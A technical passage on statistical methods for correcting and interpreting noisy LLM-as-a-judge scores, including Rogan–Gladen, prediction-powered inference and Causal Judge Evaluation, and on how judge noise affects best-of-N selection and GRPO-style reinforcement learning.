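A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it accepts a correct response. Its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. For a judge that samples its verdicts, q₁ is the average verdict probability over correct responses, and 1 − q₀ is the average over incorrect ones. If the model under evaluation has true accuracy A, the judge accepts an expected share

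p = q₁A + (1 − q₀)(1 − A)

of its responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, for which p = 0.3 + 0.6A. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 scores 0.60, and one with an accuracy of 0.95 scores 0.87. At 0.75 the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses balance, so the judge overstates every accuracy below 0.75 and understates every accuracy above it. It also shrinks differences, because a gain of ten points in accuracy raises the score by only six.

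Averaging more verdicts per response leaves p unchanged, but taking a majority vote changes q₁ and q₀ because it pushes each response's chance of acceptance towards 0 or 1. Error rates estimated from single verdicts therefore do not apply to a majority vote over five verdicts.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard solution in 1978. Collecting the terms that contain A gives

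p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)A + (1 − q₀),

and solving for A, with the observed acceptance rate p̂ in place of p, gives the estimate

Â = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the judge above, an acceptance rate of 0.60 becomes 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, which is correct. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often.

If the developer knows q₀ and q₁, the correction only shifts and stretches p̂, so it is exactly unbiased. In practice the developer estimates both from labelled responses. The numerator and denominator then both vary from sample to sample, and Â becomes a ratio estimator. With m₁ labelled responses that are correct and m₀ that are incorrect, Lee and colleagues' derivation gives

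bias ≈ [A q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ − (1 − A) q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀]/J².

With 100 labels of each kind and A = 0.5, the bias is −0.002 for the judge in the example. If the judge also scores 1,000 unlabelled responses, the standard error is 0.052, so the bias hardly matters.

Dividing by J² makes the same correction unreliable when the judge is close to guessing. If q₀ and q₁ are both 0.55, then J = 0.1, and the approximate standard error rises to 0.39 with the same numbers of responses. In about 9 percent of labelled samples, the estimated J is zero or negative. The correction is undefined when the estimate is zero, and when it is negative, a higher acceptance rate gives a lower estimated accuracy. Lee and colleagues' software replaces accuracy estimates below 0 with 0 and those above 1 with 1, which adds another bias.

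Corrections based on small labelled samples have produced impossible values, below 0 or above 1. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates from a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film data, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below 0. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 1, and for 28 of them the whole confidence interval was above 1. This paper corrected the judges' own accuracies rather than acceptance rates, so the formula may not have suited them.

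A small sample can also make the judge look too good. If the sample contains no wrongly rejected responses, the estimated sensitivity is 1, and the simplest interval includes no uncertainty about that estimate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing plausible error rates from a probability distribution, and concludes that 48 labelled items per condition were too few for a precise corrected result.

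Even a correction that reduces bias can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the votes. They used 10 percent of the votes to estimate each judge's errors. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking, while the corrected scores did so in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores reproduced it in 86 splits and the corrected scores in 46, because the noise added by the correction outweighed the bias it removed. When Lee and colleagues used 40 percent of the votes for the correction, the corrected scores reproduced the ranking in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

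### Comparisons that point the wrong way

If q₀ and q₁ describe only the judge, a developer could save labels by estimating them once, on one model's responses, and reusing them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for every later model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, so each model's true accuracy can be measured. The judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler estimated the error rates on a third of the questions and applied them to the rest. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

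| Estimate | Gemma's accuracy, biology | Gemma minus Qwen, biology | Gemma minus Qwen, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.766 | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw acceptance rate | 0.699 | −0.127 | −0.046 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | −0.330 | −0.089 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0.575 | −0.002 | −0.037 |

In biology, the judge accepted 98.8 percent of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6 percent of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. When Fiedler used Qwen's error rates for Gemma, the formula treated Gemma's low acceptance rate as a sign of many wrong answers, and returned 0.244 for a true accuracy of 0.766. For large samples, the bias from borrowed error rates is

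[A × (difference in q₁) − (1 − A) × (difference in q₀)]/J,

where the differences are the new model's rates minus the borrowed ones, and J belongs to the model that supplied the labels. Here the formula gives −0.46, which accounts for most of the actual error of −0.52. Using Gemma's own error rates removes this bias, but J is then so small that the 95 percent interval runs from 0 to 1.

The comparison between models fails for a related reason. With shared error rates, q₀ cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in raw acceptance rates divided by J. Because J is positive, the division cannot change the sign of that difference. If the judge wrongly scores Qwen higher, the corrected scores also rank Qwen higher, by a larger margin. In biology, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so a reader would have been confident that the wrong model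 was better.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate J separately for each model and report the difference with a confidence interval. This check clearly flagged a difference in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval included zero. Yet in mathematics the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically tied. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify sharing labels when two models are close.

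### Prediction-powered inference

An additive correction avoids the division. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error on the labelled responses and subtracts it from the judge's average on the unlabelled ones. Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 unlabelled responses. Of 200 labelled responses, the judge accepts 118 and people accept 100. Its acceptance rate on the labelled set is 0.09 too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51.

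If the labelled responses are a random sample of the model's responses, this estimate is exactly unbiased for any number of labels. A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much to rely on the judge:

Â = (human acceptance rate on labelled responses) + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and it approaches zero as J approaches zero. Choosing λ from the same labels reintroduces a small bias, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

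The next table compares standard errors for the two judges described earlier, with A = 0.5, 200 labels and 1,000 unlabelled responses.

| Method | q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 | q₁ = q₀ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.052 | 0.39 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.034 | 0.050 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.029 | 0.035 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the original additive method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers, and the methods could use 10 percent of the human votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 percent intervals from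 PPI++ contained the true win rate about 90 percent of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. In some comparisons, intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true rate.

The judges in that experiment were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, about 45 human votes alone give a 90 percent interval roughly 0.25 wide. PPI++ therefore does not seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed, though it did make the judges' verdicts safe to use.

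On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 0.807 instead of 0.244 and its lead at 0.149. Gemma was in fact ahead, but its true lead of 0.048 fell just below the interval of 0.059 to 0.237.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over the additive correction when the labelled set contains a different share of correct responses from the test set. Suppose the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 accepts 60 percent of a model's responses, so the true accuracy is 0.50, but the labels come from an easier set with an accuracy of 0.70. The judge accepts 72 percent of that set, overestimating its accuracy by only 0.02. The additive correction therefore returns 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, while Rogan–Gladen returns 0.50. This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also differ between the two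 sets, as they did between Gemma and Qwen.

Labellers may also differ from the people a system will serve. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this by having a language model imitate raters with particular social characteristics. They combine its ratings with human ones, and the result is valid if either their model of human ratings or their reweighting of the sample is good enough. Labellers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a developer treats their labels as the truth, the estimated q₀ and q₁ describe the judge's agreement with the labellers rather than with the correct answers. A developer who knows the labellers' error rates can correct for them if the labellers and the judge make mistakes independently.

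### Causal Judge Evaluation

Many judges return a graded score, and converting it to a yes or no discards information. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, instead learn a curve that converts each judge score into the expected value of a more expensive label. In the simplest version, the curve never falls as the judge's score rises. A more flexible version drops that restriction and can also use response length. Their method averages the converted scores and adds the average remaining error on the labelled responses, as prediction-powered inference does.

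The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, the same setup with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied labels in place of human ones. The experiment therefore shows how well one model's scores can predict another's, but not how well they predict human opinion.

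A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Intervals from the raw judge scores contained it in none of the 50 repetitions. With thousands of responses, such an interval is very narrow but centred on the wrong value. Learning the curve reduced the typical error by 72 percent. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the learned curve as exact, the intervals still contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time. This rose to about 95 percent when they refitted the curve on many resampled datasets and included the correction for remaining error.

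They also tried to evaluate the other policies without generating new responses, by applying importance weights to the standard policy's responses. For the three policies that differed from the standard one, the effective sample size was below 1 percent of the nominal size. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80 percent, but the resulting scores ordered only 47 percent of policy pairs correctly, no better than chance. Scoring fresh responses from each policy ordered 94 percent of pairs correctly. Smoothing could not make up for the lack of responses that the standard policy rarely wrote. Only 19 to 49 percent of the standard policy's responses resembled typical responses from the other three, by a test that 90 percent of each policy's own responses pass. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable, since even the identical copy of the standard policy had an effective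 sample size of 26 percent when it should have been near 100 percent.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend auditing the curve before reusing it for a new policy. The developer obtains labels for about 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses and tests whether the average gap between label and converted score is zero. The copy, the modified prompt and the larger model passed. The unhelpful policy failed because its labels were on average 0.31 lower than its converted scores. It was still correctly ranked last, but the procedure does not report its score as an absolute value. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own code.

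A policy can also pass the audit because its errors cancel, as they can in a pooled ECE. Small shifts are hard to detect too. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02, so it will often miss a shift of 0.02. A policy's responses keep changing during training, so passing one early audit doesn't show that later versions would pass.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers with human preferences. Both methods' intervals had about the right coverage, but the typical error was 0.004 for their method and 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen. They then changed the labelled set so that the first answer won 30 or 70 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the test set. With this change, their method was off by 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007.

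### How many labels can a judge save?

Unlimited free verdicts do not make labels unnecessary. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can make n random labels worth more than

n/(1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. PPI++ with the best λ reaches this limit as the number of unlabelled responses grows. For the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 and a model with an accuracy of 0.5, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth at most 320.

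The limit is tighter for the strongest models. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and the judge rejects all of its wrong responses and an equal number of correct ones. The judge agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time, yet half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, so using the judge is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many labels.

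High agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge that ignores the responses and accepts 90 percent of them at random agrees with this model's labels 82 percent of the time. Its average score is exactly right, but its ρ is zero. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and considers the effort worthwhile at about 0.4 or higher.

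Measured savings have mostly been modest. On the question-answering benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), the squared correlation ρ² between judge scores and workers' ratings was at most 0.085, so a linear correction could reduce the standard error by at most about 4 percent. Rogan–Gladen needs a better judge than PPI++ does to save anything. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed 85 percent on both before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the formula's condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

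Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving: labelling 5 percent of the responses to 5,000 prompts cut costs by a factor of fourteen. But they compared the cost of ranking five policies almost perfectly with the cost of labelling every response, rather than comparing the costs of two equally precise estimates. They also reused one set of labels for all five policies and left out the cost of audits, which they put at 10 to 20 percent.

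The factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering, because the judge may be more reliable than the model it evaluates. Graded scores can also carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B instead of its chosen answers, the same human labels gave more precise estimates, though the gain for the strongest models was still less than twofold.

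## What does optimization do with judge noise that averages to zero?

Developers average judge scores, but they also use them to pick responses and train policies. Noise that cancels out in an average can still affect selection and training, even when every score is unbiased.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a model writes 16 responses, and a judge accepts each with probability 0.5. The judge gives four verdicts per response, and the system keeps the response with the largest share of yeses. Each share averages 0.5, but the highest of the 16 averages 0.91. In 64 percent of such groups, at least one response gets four yeses. The winning score looks like a large improvement, but the judge is no more likely to accept the selected response than any of the others.

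Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Auction theorists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimates the item most. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives its size for normally distributed errors. If the items are equally good, the best of N scores is too high, on average, by the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. That maximum is about 1.77 for 16 draws. The share of yeses among four verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the formula gives an excess of 0.44. The actual excess is 0.41, because a share cannot exceed 1.

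When the responses differ in quality, selection picks better ones, but their scores still overstate how good they are. The table shows the average result of choosing among 16 responses, with ties broken at random.

| Spread of p | Verdicts per response | Winning score | Winner's actual p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| All 0.5 | 16 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
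| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 16 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

A developer can correct the winner's score by judging the winner again and reporting only the new verdicts, which on average give the value in the last column. This works only if the new verdicts don't affect the choice. If the developer rescores the top five responses and switches to whichever does best the second time, the reported score is again the highest of several noisy ones. Rescoring also doesn't change which response was chosen, and a new score from only four verdicts has a standard error of up to 0.25. The shrinkage formula for calibrated scores gives the same 0.83 in the third row without new verdicts, but only if the developer knows how p varies across responses.

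A test set can serve the same purpose. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured how much better a prompt optimizer would have done by keeping the best prompt in its archive instead of the one it chose. Picking the best prompt by its test score exaggerates the difference. When the researchers picked the prompt on one half of the test data and scored it on the other, there was practically no difference.

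The winner's curse can build up when a system repeatedly keeps whatever scores best. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it raised the number of correct answers on a fixed set of test questions. Here the noise came from the choice of questions, not from a judge. The final score exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 questions, the scores of rewrites kept in the first round overstated accuracy by an average of 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 implied by the paper's selection model.

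Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the error. Hu and Tang show that if a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard error but looks like an improvement by chance, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. In their runs, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites after the first were real improvements. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried reliably led to better final instructions.

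Selection favours responses that the judge systematically overrates, as well as responses that scored highly by chance. The overrated responses score highly again when the same judge, or a panel of similar judges, rescores them.

### Why the plain policy gradient tolerates noise

Training can be less sensitive to noise than selection. In the plain policy gradient, called REINFORCE, the policy samples a response y and receives a reward R. The update is R × s(y), where s(y) is the gradient of the response's log-probability, the direction that makes y more likely. Suppose R = θ(y) + ε, where θ(y) is the verdict probability and the noise ε averages to zero for every response. Then

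E[R s(y)] = E[θ(y) s(y)] + E[ε s(y)] = E[θ(y) s(y)].

The noise term averages to zero because s(y) is fixed once the response is known, so the average update depends only on the expected reward of each response.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between responses A and B with equal probability, and the judge accepts A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of A, and the developer subtracts 0.5 from each reward to reduce the variance. With exact probabilities as rewards, every update raises the log-odds by 0.05, before multiplying by the learning rate. With single verdicts as rewards, the update is +0.25 in 60 percent of cases and −0.25 in the other 40 percent, so the average is still 0.05. The noise does not change the average direction of learning, but it slows learning down, because it takes about 24 updates for the standard error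 of their average to fall to 0.05.

This argument holds only if the noise is drawn anew each time a response is scored. If a system stores one verdict per response and reuses it throughout training, any random error in that verdict persists. The noise must also average to zero in the final reward, which it generally does not if the software first takes a logarithm or a majority vote.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of similar noise from human answers. The researchers trained models to recommend films using Reddit requests that had about five replies each. The standard method rewards a list for matching one randomly chosen person's suggestions, and the choice of person accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the training signal. Averaging the signals over everyone who replied raised the share of people's suggestions found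 in the model's top 20 by 0.93 percentage points. A simpler method, which rewards a title if anyone suggested it, matched the standard method's 2,000-step result in 25 to 53 percent of the steps. But it also changes which lists earn a reward, so the gain from averaging is a cleaner measure of the effect of noise.

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get that response's advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this subtraction alone does not change the average direction of the update, because the other responses' rewards do not depend on the response in question. The argument fails when they do, for instance when a system rewards responses for differing from the rest of the group. With two responses per group, such a bonus has no effect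 on GRPO's updates. In an experiment on matching the spread of human opinion, GRPO with two responses per group raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a corrected method lowered it to 0.08.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because this standard deviation is computed from the same noisy scores, the update is no longer proportional to the reward, and zero-mean noise can change the update's direction.

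Suppose a group contains two responses. Response A always scores 0.60, while response B scores 0.70 three-quarters of the time and 0.10 otherwise, averaging 0.55. Without division by the standard deviation, the average update favours A. With two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, as Gao and colleagues note, so the higher score always gets +1 and the lower −1. B scores higher three-quarters of the time, so the average update favours B. The reversal fades in large groups, where one score hardly affects the standard deviation. Single yes-or-no verdicts avoid it at any group size, because a higher chance of a yes always means a higher expected advantage.

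The division also gives noise more weight when the rewards in a group are close together. For yes-or-no rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge accepts each with probability 0.95. About a third of such groups contain at least one rejection. If there is exactly one, the rejected response gets an advantage of −2.65, although it is no worse than the others. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the lower bound on the variance of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

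Averaging several verdicts does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Li and colleagues prove that in groups of eight, the scaling of 0/1 rewards stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant, because the standard deviation of a group with both 0s and 1s always lies between 0.33 and 0.50. This bound does not hold for averages of 40 verdicts. If seven responses get no yeses and the eighth gets one yes out of 40, the eighth scores only 0.025 but has an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would get for 40 yeses out of 40. If all the responses are equally good, taking more verdicts does not shrink the noise in the update, because dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up.

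This is a worst case. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on averaged rewards moved far from its starting point after about 850 steps. A Qwen model with controls on list length trained normally and did as well with averaged rewards as with 0/1 rewards.

Evidence on removing the division by the group's standard deviation is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were graded and noisy, but made little difference for math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents that usually failed and received a small extra reward for predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, the division turned tiny differences in the extra reward into full-sized training signals, and performance collapsed. Li and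 colleagues, by contrast, found that dividing by group helped their 2-billion-parameter model with both kinds of reward. An alternative is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which noise from one prompt barely affects.

### Dropping groups with identical rewards

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. Many systems drop such groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) proves that dropping them biases the remaining advantages in a way that depends on how hard the prompt is.

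Let p now be the probability that a response to the prompt earns a reward of 1. The group's average reward is an unbiased estimate of p over all groups, but not over mixed groups alone. Given a mixed group of G responses, its expected value is

(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G).

For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and eight responses, the expected average reward of a mixed group is 0.176, so the advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. They are too low in every mixed group, because even one success gives an average of 0.125, which is above 0.1. For an easy prompt with p = 0.9, they are too high by the same amount on average. At p = 0.5 the bias is zero. Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

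The effect on training is smaller than this suggests. A group with uniform rewards would have contributed zero anyway, so for any single prompt, dropping such groups changes the size of the average update but not its direction. Yang and colleagues also prove that correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit. At p = 0.1, their average advantage is 0.79 instead of 0.90. This shortfall arises because the group average includes each response's own reward, which multiplies the average advantage by 7/8 for right and wrong responses alike. A larger learning rate offsets it.

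But each prompt's weight can change. If the system keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets 1.8 times its normal weight, and one with p = 0.01 gets 13 times. Yang and colleagues' correction gives hard prompts more weight, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. With graded scores, a filter that drops groups whose scores are close but not identical can also change the direction, because those groups would have contributed to it.

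Judge noise affects which groups remain in the batch. Suppose eight responses to a prompt are equally good and the judge gives one verdict on each. If it accepts each response with probability 0.5, the group is mixed 99 percent of the time, compared with only 8 percent at a probability of 0.99. A system that replaces dropped groups with new prompts will therefore fill its batches with prompts where the judge's acceptance probability is near 0.5, even when there is nothing to learn from them.

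### Clipping and random rewards

A reward that doesn't depend on the response directly tests whether a training method turns noise into a trend. Every policy earns the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used a two-armed bandit, a problem with two possible actions, and gave both actions the same average reward. REINFORCE favored neither action, but GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

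They found a similar split when they trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on mathematics problems with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the true gradient more closely, left accuracy unchanged. GRPO changed it considerably, as did PPO, an older method with the same clipping rule. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another, so random rewards did not reliably improve the model.

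Dividing by the standard deviation cannot explain this drift on its own. If the rewards are unrelated to the responses, so are the advantages, and the average update is zero with or without the division. Clipping is a more likely cause. GRPO often takes several steps on the same batch, and clipping stops moving a token's probability further in one direction once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20 percent. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but for a likely token, clipping limits only the decreases. If a token has probability 0.9, clipping stops decreases at 0.72 but never stops increases, because the upper limit would be 1.08. If a token has probability 0.1, clipping stops changes in both directions, at 0.08 and 0.12.

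*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this explanation and notes that experiments with random rewards have produced conflicting findings about it. The size of the effect also depends on how far each batch moves the policy. If a system takes only one step per batch, starting from the policy that wrote the responses, clipping never occurs.

### How much of a score difference is noise

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a judge is useful for training only if it can tell those responses apart. Good agreement with labels over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that it can. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a judge's scores can vary strongly between prompts but be of little help in picking the best response to a given prompt.

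The split of score variance used for shrinkage also applies within a group. For a single yes-or-no verdict, the variance is

Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

Let φ be the share of the total that comes from the first term, the stable differences between responses. It also equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. Averaging K independent verdicts divides only the second term, the noise, by K, so the stable share of the variance in the average score, called its reliability, is

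Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ).

This Spearman–Brown formula dates from 1910. Under the Beta–Binomial model, it gives the weight w that shrinkage puts on the observed score.

| φ | 1 verdict | 5 verdicts | 20 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Even large differences between responses can give a low φ. Suppose the judge accepts half the responses with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. The stable variance is 0.04 and the noise variance is 0.21, so φ is 0.16. Noise makes up 84 percent of the variance in a single verdict and still about half the variance in the average of five verdicts.

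Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive how often noise gives a response the wrong sign. If the errors are normal, a response one standard deviation from the group's true mean gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and SNR is the stable variance divided by the noise variance. In the example, with 16 responses per group, this is about 67 percent with one verdict per response and 84 percent with five.

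### Screening judges before training

A developer can measure the signal-to-noise ratio before spending anything on training. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how they did this for a family of models built for legal, tax and news work. They took a fixed set of prompts with several responses each, and the judge scored every response several times. The variance of repeated scores for the same response gives the judge noise. The average variance between responses, using one randomly chosen score for each, gives the total spread that training would see. Then

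SNR² = (total spread / judge noise) − 1.

Here SNR is a ratio of standard deviations, so its square is the ratio of variances in the previous formula. If the total variance of the scores is 0.05 and the noise variance is 0.04, four fifths of the variance is noise, SNR² is 0.25 and SNR is 0.5. The calculation uses one score per response because their training also did. Averaging repeated scores first would have made the judge look more reliable than it is in use.

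They used the ratio to reject combinations of judge model, prompt and reasoning effort whose scores were mostly noise. They call the ratio an imperfect measure, but found that it helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They did not try to maximize it, because a judge can be consistent but wrong. They still checked the judges against experts.

Noise can look like signal in simpler measures. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts how many pairs of responses in a group get the same reward, and treats fewer ties as a sign that the judge distinguishes more responses. But noise also breaks ties. If every response has p = 0.5 and gets four verdicts, only 27 percent of pairs will tie on average, even though the responses are equally good.

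### RAR²: dropping unreliable criteria

Many judges score a response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and some criteria produce much noisier verdicts than others. *RAR²* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities, presents a method that removes the noisy criteria during training. The method builds on Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which uses the weighted average of all the verdicts as the reward.

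For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the judge gives five yes-or-no verdicts on every criterion for every response. The software then fits a Beta–Binomial model to each criterion's 16 counts of yeses and computes the probability that the reliability of the average verdict is at least one half, which for five verdicts means that φ is at least 1/6. If this probability is below 0.55, the software drops the criterion for the whole group and rescales the remaining weights, unless the criterion has a very large weight or there is too little evidence to judge it. GRPO then uses the resulting scores as usual, including dividing by the standard deviation.

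The experiments trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and used gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The tasks covered medicine, finance, law and other professional work. The experiments also compared two rival methods, ARL, which trains on one class of criteria at a time, and POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, without checking whether those differences are stable. The table shows average scores on five test sets, in percent.

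| Policy | RaR | ARL | POW3R | RAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.6 | 31.3 | 32.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 47.5 |

RAR² had the highest score on every test set. Its gain over RaR did not come from extra sampling, because RaR also averaged five verdicts per criterion. The judge used in training also graded the tests, but experts who compared answers without knowing which method produced them also favored RAR². They preferred the 4B model trained with RAR² on 72 of 100 medical questions and the one trained with RaR on 9. In finance and law, the figures were 79 for RAR² and 18 for RaR.

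Dropping the same share of criteria at random gave lower scores than RaR on every test set, so removing the right ones was essential. At a threshold of 0.40, the method dropped fewer than 2 percent of criteria and gained at most 0.6 points over RaR, while at 0.70 it dropped 12 to 26 percent and did worse than RaR. Five verdicts were about enough, since using seven took 40 percent more judge calls and lowered performance in three of four settings. Because the calls ran in parallel, training took less than 3 percent longer than with RaR.

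On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, more than 40 percent of criteria were unstable. The standard was strict, because a criterion counted as unstable if, on more than about a quarter of the responses, even one of five verdicts differed from the others. An unstable criterion could still pass the filter if the responses differed enough.

The filter is subject to a version of the optimizer's curse, because the same five verdicts decide whether a criterion counts and then supply its reward. A criterion is therefore more likely to be kept when chance differences look stable. Dropping criteria also makes each response's reward depend on the other responses in the group, so the argument for subtracting the group average no longer holds exactly. The test results suggest that the benefit of removing noise outweighed these effects.

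On the finance and law tasks, the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts reportedly conflicted with expert labels on 27.8 percent of items under RaR and 1.8 percent under RAR². The filter and the experts together excluded only about 16 percent of items, so at least 10 points of that 26-point drop must come from something else, such as differences between the two sets of expert labels.

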